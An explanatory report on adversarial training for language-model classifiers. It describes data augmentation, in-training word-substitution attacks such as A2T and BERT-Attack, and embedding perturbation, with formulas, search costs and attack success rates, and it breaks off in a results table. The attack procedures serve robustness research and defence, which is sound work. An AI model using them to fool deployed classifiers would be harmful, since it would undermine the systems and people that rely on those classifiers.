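# Adversarial training for language models by data augmentation, input-space perturbation and embedding-space perturbation

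## What adversarial training is and how the three families differ

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail. Each altered input comes with the correct answer, and training adjusts the model to give that answer. Researchers developed the method for image recognition and later applied it to language models. They usually use it to make models harder to attack, though some use it to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

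Adversarial training methods for language models fall into three families. Data augmentation adds altered texts to the training data before training starts. Input-space perturbation searches for altered texts during training. Embedding-space perturbation changes the numbers the model uses to represent the text, rather than the text itself.

### A film review with one word changed

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the failure that adversarial training is meant to prevent. A sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless", the classifier rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence, even though any reader would still see it as praise.

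The altered phrase is an adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong or misbehaves. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which dealt with images and changes too small for a person to see. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a definition for any kind of data in its taxonomy of attacks (2025): a test input that is similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For a chat model, the failure is a harmful reply instead of a wrong label.

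"Similar" needs a precise definition, because an attack that changes a review's meaning has not fooled the classifier. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler, the program that found "Spotless", set three conditions for an altered text in *Is BERT Really Robust?* People must still give it the original label, it must mean the same as the original, and it must read as natural, grammatical language. Automatic checks enforce these conditions only roughly. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) found an altered review in TextFooler's search space in which "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling". A classifier should change its label for that review, and training it to keep the original label would teach it a mistake.

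Anyone who attacks or defends a model therefore has to choose a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that an attacker or a training method may use. Ivgi and Berant write it $S(x)$ for an input $x$. Their set contains every text made by replacing some words of $x$ with synonyms from a dictionary. They cap the number of replacements, commonly at 10% or 20% of the words, and filter out synonyms that don't suit the context. A model is robust at $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every member of $S(x)$ the same label. A member of $S(x)$ that receives a different label is an adversarial example. Robustness in this sense depends on the set, so a model that withstands every synonym swap may still fail on a typing error.

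### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, in a table called the embedding matrix. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) denotes the vocabulary by $\mathcal{V}$ and the embedding matrix by $W^E$, which has $d$ rows and $|\mathcal{V}|$ columns, one column per token. A text of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ columns of $d$ numbers, from which the model computes everything else.

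The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. For a classifier, it is normally minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. On the original film review that probability was 0.99, so the loss was about 0.01. On the altered review the classifier was "100%" sure of the wrong label. If that figure is rounded to the nearest per cent, the correct label had a probability below 0.005 and the loss was above 5.3.

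The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on changes slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and move the input in the direction that raises the loss.

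### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed one thing in that goal. Before computing the loss on an example, they let an adversary alter the input in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

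Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the perturbation added to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. $W$ is the largest loss the adversary can cause on one example. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every $\delta$ whose size is below a limit $\varepsilon$. Adding a perturbation to a word makes no sense, so for text one can instead write $\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$, where $S(x)$ is the set of permitted rewordings of $x$.

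The formula reads from the inside out, starting with $W$. The inner maximisation attacks the model by searching for the perturbation with the highest loss while the model stays fixed. The outer minimisation then updates the model to lower that loss. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch, so each attack targets the model as updated so far. Many implementations also train on the unaltered example so that the model continues to perform well on normal inputs. For example, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally.

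Adversarial training differs from training on noisy data because it seeks perturbations that maximize the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise mostly misses the direction in which the loss rises, because its expected dot product with any given direction is zero.

The objective is attractive because a small enough worst loss over $\mathcal{S}$ guarantees that no permitted alteration can fool the model, even one found by a future attack. But the guarantee holds only if the search finds the maximum. A weak search returns perturbations that do little harm, so training lowers the loss on those and never includes the worst inputs. Much of the difference between the families is in how they approximate this maximum, which is hard to do for text.

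### Why text cannot be nudged

An image is a grid of brightness values, and each value can move by a tiny amount. Goodfellow and colleagues start from the observation that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

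$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the resulting perturbation. They explain its force with a simple sum. Suppose a unit in the network adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average magnitude $m$. If every input shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the unfavourable direction, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. No single pixel has moved noticeably, yet with enough pixels the total moves a long way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues adopted, replaces the one step with several smaller ones and after each step returns the image to the permitted region if it has strayed outside.

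Nothing comparable works on words, because there is no word one per cent of the way from "Perfect" to "Spotless". Token numbers do not help either, because they are only labels, and tokens with adjacent numbers may have unrelated meanings. Any change to a text swaps, inserts or deletes at least one whole character, which a reader can see. Attackers of text models therefore have to settle for changes that preserve the meaning, whereas attackers of image models aim for changes that people cannot perceive.

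The inner maximisation then becomes a search through a finite but very long list. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, calculate that a text of $N$ words with $M possible synonyms each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, since each word can also be left unchanged. With eight substitutes per word, the five words "Perfect performance by the actor" have 59,048 altered versions, and a twenty-word review has about $10^{19}$. For the perturbation set that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) defined on the IMDB collection of film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the median review has $10^{31}$ variants. Nobody can run a model on all of them, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the inner maximisation over text as a hard combinatorial problem.

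One option is to search only the more promising part of the list. Gradients can still help with this. Yoo and Qi use them to estimate which words matter most to the prediction, then try substitutes for those words first. But each substitute has to be an actual word, and the search has to run the model to measure its effect on the loss.

The other option is to perturb the embeddings instead of the text. Embeddings are lists of real numbers, so they can change by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this for text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ denotes the embeddings of the text $x$, the model receives $\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta$, where $\delta$ contains one small vector for each token. In the version that Fu and Wang describe for chat models, each of these vectors has length at most $\varepsilon$. The perturbation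 set is continuous, as it is for images, so the gradient steps from image work apply with little change.

The drawback is that the perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only to stabilize the classifier, and said it was not intended as a defence against attack, because an adversary who supplies text presumably has no access to the embedding layer. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) later mapped perturbed embeddings to the nearest token in the vocabulary and found that perturbations could change the representation substantially without changing the nearest token. This gap between embeddings and text matters in practice because attackers of deployed systems supply text, as *SecPO* (2026) notes of its own setting. It also motivates the matching argument, that a defence trained in the space where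 an attack operates should resist that attack best.

### Two questions that separate the families

The division into three families comes from *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), which used it to compare methods on sentiment classification. A method's family depends only on when it makes the altered examples and where it applies the change.

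| Family | When it makes the examples | Where it applies the change | Representative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Once, before the training run | In the text | Back-translation: translate a text into another language and back, and keep the reworded result |
| Input-space perturbation | During the run, against the current model | In the text | A2T: swap influential words for synonyms until the label flips |
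| Embedding-space perturbation | During the run, against the current model | In the embeddings | PGD-AT: take a few PGD steps on the embeddings of each training text |

Two questions with two answers each give four combinations, so a fourth family is possible, one that computes embedding perturbations before training. There is little reason to use it, because these perturbations depend on the current model's gradient and take only about one extra gradient computation per step. Computing them in advance would save little computation, and they would go out of date as the model changed.

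The table slightly simplifies when examples are made. Altinisik and colleagues say that both families that work during training make new examples at every training iteration. But Yoo and Qi, who designed A2T, generate a new set of examples before each epoch, a full pass through the training data. They do this because attacks on text usually need other neural networks, which do not fit in memory on the same graphics processor as a model in training. The examples still follow the model as it changes, but with a delay. Ivgi and Berant call generation before training offline and generation during training online.

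Data augmentation also fits the min-max objective loosely. Back-translation rewords text without using the model being trained, so the new text may not raise the loss. It samples from the perturbation set, while the other families search that set for the perturbation that maximizes the loss. Data augmentation here also includes attacking an already trained model, adding the successful examples to the data and training again, because the examples stay fixed during the new run.

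Altinisik and colleagues call the data augmentation family "pre-training data augmentation", which is likely to mislead. In work on language models, pretraining normally means the long initial training on a large body of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning means the shorter training that follows, on examples of a particular task. The augmentation in their study happens before the fine-tuning run and is not part of pretraining a language model. The same paper uses "pre-trained" in the normal sense too, so the reader has to tell the two meanings apart by context.

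Other papers use different terms and categories. Yoo and Qi use "vanilla adversarial training" to mean training on examples altered in the input space. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) treats adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence, alongside methods that detect or control perturbations and methods that certify robustness. Certification, the approach of Jia and colleagues, computes an upper limit on the worst loss over the whole perturbation set instead of searching for bad examples, and it falls outside this report's three families.

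### Measuring the outcome

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack succeeds, so lower is better for the defender. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly when one particular attack is applied. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every attack tried.

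Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack flips 600 of those 900 labels. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 67% and accuracy under attack is 30%. If a second attack flips 100 of the remaining 300, robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate depends on the denominator. Altinisik and colleagues define it as successful attacks over the number of samples, and if that means all 1,000 reviews, the first attack's success rate would be 60% instead of 67%.

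Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound. Finding the true figure would require checking every member of the perturbation set, so Ivgi and Berant run two search algorithms with up to 2,000 model evaluations for each example and count the example as robust if neither finds a failure. A longer or better search can only lower the reported figure. The attack success rate means little without clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is wrong half the time on a test set split evenly between positive and negative reviews.

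## Making altered examples before training

Because data augmentation makes its altered texts in advance, the training run itself is ordinary fine-tuning on a larger dataset. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a transformation, which is any rule that turns a text into an altered text.
2. Apply it to each training text, usually several times, to generate variants.
3. Give each variant the label of the text it came from.
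4. Filter out variants that are garbled or no longer mean the same.
5. Mix the remaining variants with the original examples.
6. Train the model once on the mixture.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, write $q(\hat{x}\mid x)$ for the transformation, since it usually involves chance and can produce many variants $\hat{x}$ of one text $x$. With $N$ training texts and $m$ variants of each, step 6 solves

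$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\theta,\hat{x}_{ij},y_i)\Big],\qquad \hat{x}_{ij}\sim q(\hat{x}\mid x_i)$$

Unlike the min-max objective, this sum contains no inner maximisation.

Step 3 is safe only if the transformation is valid, which Xie and colleagues define as every variant having the same true label as its original. No automatic rule for rewriting text always meets that condition, so the filter in step 4 is important.

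### Random synonyms

The simplest transformation swaps words for synonyms at random. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) illustrates it with a line from a film review: "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life". The line praises the film, so its label is positive. The program picks $n=\alpha l$ words, where $l$ is the number of words in the sentence and $\alpha$ is the share to change. It skips very common words such as "the" and replaces each chosen word with a random synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. One result is "A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life".

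Two of the substitutes change the meaning. "Lamentable" can mean sad, but said of a film it usually means bad. "Backward" is a synonym of "back", but not in the sense used in "back roads". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) found that methods that take substitutes from WordNet generally have the second fault, because they ignore which sense of the word the sentence uses.

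For a training set of 500 texts, Wei and Zou recommend 16 variants per text with $\alpha=0.05$, and for 5,000 or more texts, four variants with $\alpha=0.1$. Higher values of $\alpha$ lowered accuracy, probably because so many swaps changed the sentence's meaning. They also expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT, but they were measuring accuracy on unaltered text. When Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on up to 12 random synonym variants of each text, it became harder to attack.

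Their version depends on strict filtering. It rejects a swap that changes the word's part of speech, raises the text's perplexity (how improbable a language model rates it) by more than 25%, or makes the surrounding 15 words too different from the original, as scored by a sentence-comparison model. Without such checks the output can be nonsense. TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes API*, part of the manual for an open-source attack library, shows a tool that replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space turning "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I notable create, I do not understand".

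### Back-translation

Back-translation rewrites the whole sentence at once, so several words and their order can change together. Xie and colleagues used a pair of translation models to translate English sentences into French and back. The review line might become "A sad and superior human comedy that unfolds on the small roads of life". The result is usually grammatical because the model generates a complete sentence.

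The main setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how often the translator picks a less likely word. Xie and colleagues got valid but identical paraphrases at temperature 0, and very diverse but barely readable ones at 1. They found that values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best, and describe the choice as a trade-off between diversity and validity, since every change that makes a variant more different also risks changing its label.

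Back-translation gives no control over which words are preserved. This matters little for sentiment, which is often spread over the sentence, but in topic classification a few keywords may decide the label. One remedy, listed in the survey *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021), is to screen the results with a second model. TextAttack includes a ready-made back-translation tool.

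Xie and colleagues mostly used their paraphrases on unlabelled text, training the model to make the same prediction for a text and its paraphrase. Using back-translation for data augmentation is simpler, because each paraphrase keeps the original text's label and is added to the training set.

### SSMBA: corrupt the text, then rebuild it

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, damage a text and let a language model repair it. The repair comes from a masked language model, which has learned to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. The method goes as follows:

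1. Pick a share of the tokens at random.
2. Hide 80% of the picked tokens, replace 10% with random tokens and leave 10% as they are.
3. Have the masked language model fill each picked position, sampling from all the words it considers possible.
4. Repeat until there are five variants of each text.

In a test on product reviews, the best share of words to pick was 45%, or about six words of the review line. With five of those six hidden, the model might receive "A ___, superior ___ ___ played out on the ___ ___ of life" and return "A tender, superior family drama played out on the quiet streets of life". The variant describes a different film but is still praise.

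The masked language model receives only the damaged text, not the label, so it can produce a variant that no longer fits the label. If the hidden words had included "superior" and the model had filled the gap with "tedious", the text would no longer be praise. Ng and colleagues therefore allow an alternative to step 3 of the general procedure. A classifier trained on the original data, called a teacher, labels each variant with either one class or a probability for each class. In the product-review test, a good teacher's probabilities worked better than the inherited labels, but a poor teacher's labels made the results worse.

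Ng and colleagues designed SSMBA to help classifiers cope with text from unfamiliar sources, such as reviews of another kind of product, not to defend against attackers. Altinisik and colleagues later tested it as a defence.

### Offline adversarial augmentation

None of these transformations takes any account of the model's mistakes. Offline adversarial augmentation starts from them. Ivgi and Berant describe it in three steps: train a model in the usual way, attack it on each training text, and train a new model on the original texts plus the altered ones that the attack found. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of the first model, the attack looks for

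$$\hat{x}_i \approx \arg\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(\theta_0, x', y_i)$$

This is the inner maximisation of adversarial training, carried out once and against a model that the trainer then discards.

Suppose the first model classifies the review line as positive mainly because of the word "superior". The attack replaces that word with synonyms, and "outstanding" flips the prediction to negative because "sad" now has more weight. "A sad, outstanding human comedy" is then added to the training set with the label "positive".

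The altered examples usually come from attacks built to test models. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used TextFooler and PWWS, which search for synonyms that flip the model's prediction. Both programs require the model's predictions but not its gradients.

### MixADA: interpolating between examples

Si and colleagues object that an attack can never supply enough examples, because a text has far too many possible rewordings. Their own method, known as both AMDA and MixADA, adds a technique called mixup, which makes new training points by averaging existing ones:

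$$\hat{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \hat{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Words cannot be averaged, so here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are lists of numbers that BERT computes from the two texts in one of its upper layers. The labels are also lists, $(1,0)$ for positive and $(0,1)$ for negative.

Mixing the attacked review line, labelled $(1,0)$, with a negative review at $\lambda=0.7$ gives a mixture labelled $(0.7,0.3)$, so training pushes the model to answer "70% positive" at that point. If the attacked line is mixed with its own original instead, the mixture's label is positive because both texts are labelled positive. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) describes this pairing of a text with its attacked version as a sliding scale, from training only on adversarial examples at $\lambda=0$ to training only on clean ones at $\lambda=1$. Si and colleagues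 allow any pairing, including two originals or two attacked texts, and use the ordinary loss on the unmixed texts as well as the loss on the mixtures.

MixADA fits this family imperfectly, because its mixed examples don't correspond to any text. It belongs here because an attack generates its adversarial examples before training, and because it chooses the mixing weight $\lambda$ at random, whereas embedding-space methods would follow the gradient. Si and colleagues reported clear gains over plain adversarial augmentation, but a later benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), found MixADA at best about equal to plain augmentation.

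### Aimed variants and diverse variants

An offline attack produces variants that target a model's weaknesses, whereas random synonym replacement, back-translation and SSMBA only add variety. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation for the TextAttack library, divides an attack into four parts: a transformation, constraints on the result, a goal such as a flipped label, and a search method for reaching that goal. For plain augmentation, Morris and colleagues kept only the transformation and the constraints, so the variants are not steered towards the model's errors.

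Altinisik and colleagues include diverse variants even though these fit the min-max objective only loosely, noting that augmentation does not need to be adversarial. The survey by Goyal and colleagues has a narrower category, "adversarial training by data augmentation", for methods that generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data. It covers methods that change words, write texts with a generative model, or append distracting sentences to a reading passage.

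Grouping random and adversarial augmentation together makes sense for someone who has to run the training. In both, the trainer prepares a fixed set of altered texts that keep their original labels and trains once, so the code and most of the pitfalls are the same. The results can also be similar. Ivgi and Berant found that a dozen random variants per text protected a model about as well as examples from an offline attack, or better. The practical difference is in what the defender must know. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial augmentation requires choosing an attack in advance, and the real attacker may use a different one.

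### What speaks for the family

Of the three families, data augmentation takes the least compute to train with, according to Altinisik and colleagues, because it generates its examples only once. A team can also reuse the same examples for several models. Since generation happens before training, it can use tools that would be too slow to run during training, such as a pair of translation models.

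Altinisik and colleagues also say that back-translation and SSMBA preserve meaning because both take the whole text into account. They give this as the reason clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary BERT. The argument does not extend to word swaps, which take only one position into account at a time.

Altered examples can also be generated without gradients. Making diverse variants doesn't involve the model being defended, and attacks such as TextFooler need only its predictions. A team can therefore still augment its data when it fine-tunes a model through a vendor's service and has no access to the model's internals.

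### How it goes wrong, and how to tell

Aimed examples exploit the weaknesses of $\theta_0$, but the newly trained model may have different ones. It can then withstand the stored examples and still fail under a fresh attack, so a good score on stored examples is not evidence of robustness. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences and attacked it with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to about 6%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed and adding no defence. The second model scored 45% on the examples stored from the first attack, but only 3% under a fresh attack.

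Poor coverage affects both aimed and diverse variants. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, a short film-review sentence had about 28 permitted rewordings on average, so a dozen variants covered much of the set. A full-length IMDB review had about $10^{64}$. If robustness is still rising as the trainer adds variants, coverage may be poor. For the short sentences, the first random variant brought most of the gain, while for the IMDB reviews the gain grew until there were about eight per text. The trainer can also generate new variants with the same transformation and check whether the model does worse on them than on the ones it trained on. Adding more examples does not always help, though. When Si and colleagues attacked a larger share of the training texts, robustness did not consistently improve.

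Wrong labels are the hardest fault to detect from the scores. One example is the review Ivgi and Berant found in which "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling". In another of their examples, the task was to answer from a passage whether a Chevrolet truck had a GMC version. The attack changed "not available as a GMC" to "not affordable as a GMC", so the passage no longer supported the answer "no". A fall in clean accuracy can be a symptom of wrong labels, but according to Si and colleagues it can also happen because the distribution of adversarial examples differs greatly from that of clean data.

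Having people label a sample directly tests whether altered texts keep their original labels. Ivgi and Berant gave annotators either an original text or a variant, never both. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the annotators chose the recorded label for 89% of the originals, 91.5% of the random variants and 83.5% of the variants found by attack, even after strict filtering. Attacks are more likely to change the correct label because they search for texts that the model labels differently from the original, and changing the meaning is an easy way to produce one.

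Stricter filters help preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave fewer adversarial examples to train on. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two synonym attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the filters, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

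## Searching for changed wording during training

Input-space perturbation moves the making of altered texts into the training run, which becomes a loop:

1. Take a batch of training texts.
2. For each text, search the permitted word changes for the combination that raises the current model's loss most.
3. Give the altered text the label of its original.
4. Update the model on the original and altered texts together.
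5. Go back to step 1, so that the next search attacks the updated model.

Yoo and Qi write the goal of this loop as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]$$

where $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds for $x$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the altered texts count. They used $\alpha=1$, which weights the two losses equally, and did not tune it. A trainer doesn't have to program all this from scratch, because Morris and colleagues included an adversarial training module in TextAttack.

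### Why the loop needs a search

If each of $m$ words can be kept or replaced with one of $n$ candidates, there are $(n+1)^m$ possible texts, which is too many to test them all. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, there are $11^{20}$, or about $6.7\times10^{20}$, and a machine testing a million texts per second would need 21 million years.

Limiting the number of replaced words helps when the text is short. If each word has 10 candidates and at most two words of a 20-word text may change, there are 200 versions with one replacement and 19,000 with two. A trainer could test that many for one text, but hardly for thousands of texts in every epoch. The limit barely helps with long texts. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) attacked IMDB reviews averaging 215 words. With 10 candidates per word and up to 21 replacements, a review of that length still has roughly $10^{50}$ versions.

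Greedy search avoids most of this work by choosing one word at a time. It tries every candidate for the first word, keeps the one that raises the model's loss the most, and moves on to the next word without revisiting earlier choices. For 20 words and 10 candidates per word, one pass tries about 200 texts. TextFooler works this way, and Jin and colleagues note that its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

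### How A2T alters one text

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", as a greedy attack cheap enough to run inside the loop. For each text it does the following:

1. Rank the words by their influence on the loss.
2. Take the most influential word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors.
3. Discard the neighbours that fail the constraints on meaning and grammar.
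4. Run the model on the text with each remaining neighbour in place, and keep the one that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability.
5. Stop if the model now predicts the wrong label. Otherwise go to the next word in the ranking.

The ranking in step 1 comes from the gradient. If $e_i$ is the embedding of word $x_i$, the word's importance is

$$I(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\right\rVert_1$$

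A2T scores each word by summing the absolute values of the components of the loss gradient with respect to the word's embedding, so a word scores highly if small changes to its embedding would change the loss a lot. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for the whole text. TextFooler instead deletes each word in turn and reruns the model, so a 215-word review needs 215 extra runs before any word is replaced. When Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988.

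Step 2 needs word vectors in which close neighbours are synonyms. Ordinary word vectors are unsuitable, because they reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, it minimises

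$$\sum_{(u,w)\in \mathrm{Ant}}\max\big(0,\,1-d(u,w)\big)\;+\;\sum_{(u,w)\in \mathrm{Syn}}d(u,w)\;+\;P$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. $P$ penalises moving words away from their original neighbours, which preserves the information already in the vectors. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

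A2T uses further checks to prevent substitutions such as replacing an adjective with "afford". A substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the two word vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The old and new texts must also have a similarity score of at least 0.9 from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained here to compare sentences. Yoo and Qi chose DistilBERT because the sentence encoder in TextFooler can use up to 9 GB of graphics memory, about ten times as much as DistilBERT. A2T replaces at most 10% of the words in a text.

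### How much of the data A2T attacks

Yoo and Qi train the model for one ordinary epoch, because there is little point in attacking a model that has not learned the task, and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, they shuffle the training set and attack its texts until they have enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of its size (4,000 for their 20,000 IMDB reviews). They skip any text on which the attack fails. They then train the model on all the original texts plus the new examples. To save time, they let each search run the model at most 200 times during training, compared with 2,000 in the final tests.

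Of the shares tested between 0 and 100% on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model, although the exact value made little difference. The quota also gets harder to fill as the model becomes more robust. By the end of training, the attack succeeded on only 12.7% of test reviews. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield about 2,500 examples, so later epochs may need more computation and still produce fewer examples.

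### What greedy search can miss

Suppose a classifier gives a review's correct label a probability of 0.99, and the attack may replace two words. One substitute for the first word lowers the probability to 0.70 and another lowers it only to 0.80, so greedy search keeps the 0.70 substitute. The best substitute for the second word then lowers the probability to 0.60, and the attack fails. If the search had kept the 0.80 substitute instead, the same second substitute might have lowered the probability to 0.40 and changed the classifier's prediction.

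Beam search reduces this risk by carrying several partly altered texts forward at once. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of altered texts, which it repeatedly changes and recombines. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared these algorithms using the same permitted substitutes for each. With substitutes drawn from counter-fitted vectors and a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, gradient-ranked greedy search fooled the model on 33.2% of texts, using 55 model runs per success. Beam search with eight texts reached 42.7% with 5,546 runs, and particle swarm optimisation reached 47.2% with 20,279. Greedy search therefore missed about three in ten of the reviews that an attack could flip, and possibly more. The gap was much smaller on single sentences from film reviews, where greedy search succeeded on 19.8% and both slower methods on 21.8%.

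The gradient ranking helped less than one might expect. Trying the words in random order still fooled the model on 29.9% of the Yelp reviews, but it replaced 8.2% of the words on average, compared with 6.2% with the ranking. Each extra replacement is another chance to change the review's meaning.

A further limitation of A2T is that it stops searching as soon as the model's prediction flips, so the texts it trains on fool the model but need not be the worst in the perturbation set. In a task with two labels, the prediction flips when the correct label's probability falls below one half, where the loss is about 0.69. Another rewording might have a loss several times higher. Best-first search, which Ivgi and Berant use, can at least return to earlier choices. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) aims instead to certify the model for every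 combination of synonyms, without searching.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

With counter-fitted vectors, a word has the same neighbours in every sentence, whether or not they fit. A2T-MLM, Yoo and Qi's variant, addresses this by taking its 20 candidates from BERT's masked language model. It keeps the ranking, the part-of-speech check, the DistilBERT check and the 10% limit. But it drops the minimum similarity between word vectors, which was the main protection against substitutes that fit the sentence but mean something else, such as "bad" for "good" in "The acting was good".

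BERT-Attack also uses BERT's predictions but differs from A2T-MLM in several ways. Li, Ma and colleagues rank words without gradients, by replacing each one with a mask and recording how far the model's score for the correct label falls:

$$I_{w_i}=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $S$ is the sentence, $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence with word $w_i$ masked, and $o_y$ is the model's raw score for the correct label $y$. This takes one model run per word, but it works on models whose gradients are unavailable.

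The attack finds candidates by giving BERT the complete sentence with nothing masked. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as likely, but leaving "cat" visible keeps BERT's predictions closer to the original word. A single pass also supplies candidates for every position. For rare words that BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and ranks them by the probability BERT assigns them. It then removes very common words and, in sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT does not distinguish from synonyms.

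The remaining limits are loose. BERT-Attack can replace up to 40% of the words and requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021).

Li, Ma and colleagues built BERT-Attack to test models and tried it for training only offline. They attacked training texts from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that the model must label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Further fine-tuning on the altered texts raised accuracy under a fresh BERT-Attack from 7.9% to 23.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. To use BERT-Attack in the training loop, a trainer substitutes it for $A(\theta,x,y)$. Altinisik and colleagues grouped it with A2T and A2T-MLM as an input-space method.

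### What A2T achieved

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on four datasets: IMDB, Yelp, single sentences from film reviews (MR), and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs like those in MNLI. They ran each training setup three times with different random seeds and attacked 1,000 test texts. They used their own two attacks, TextFooler, PWWS, a particle swarm attack (PSO), and BAE, which also takes its substitutes from BERT. The table gives attack success rates (%) for BERT after ordinary training and after training with A2T.

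| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
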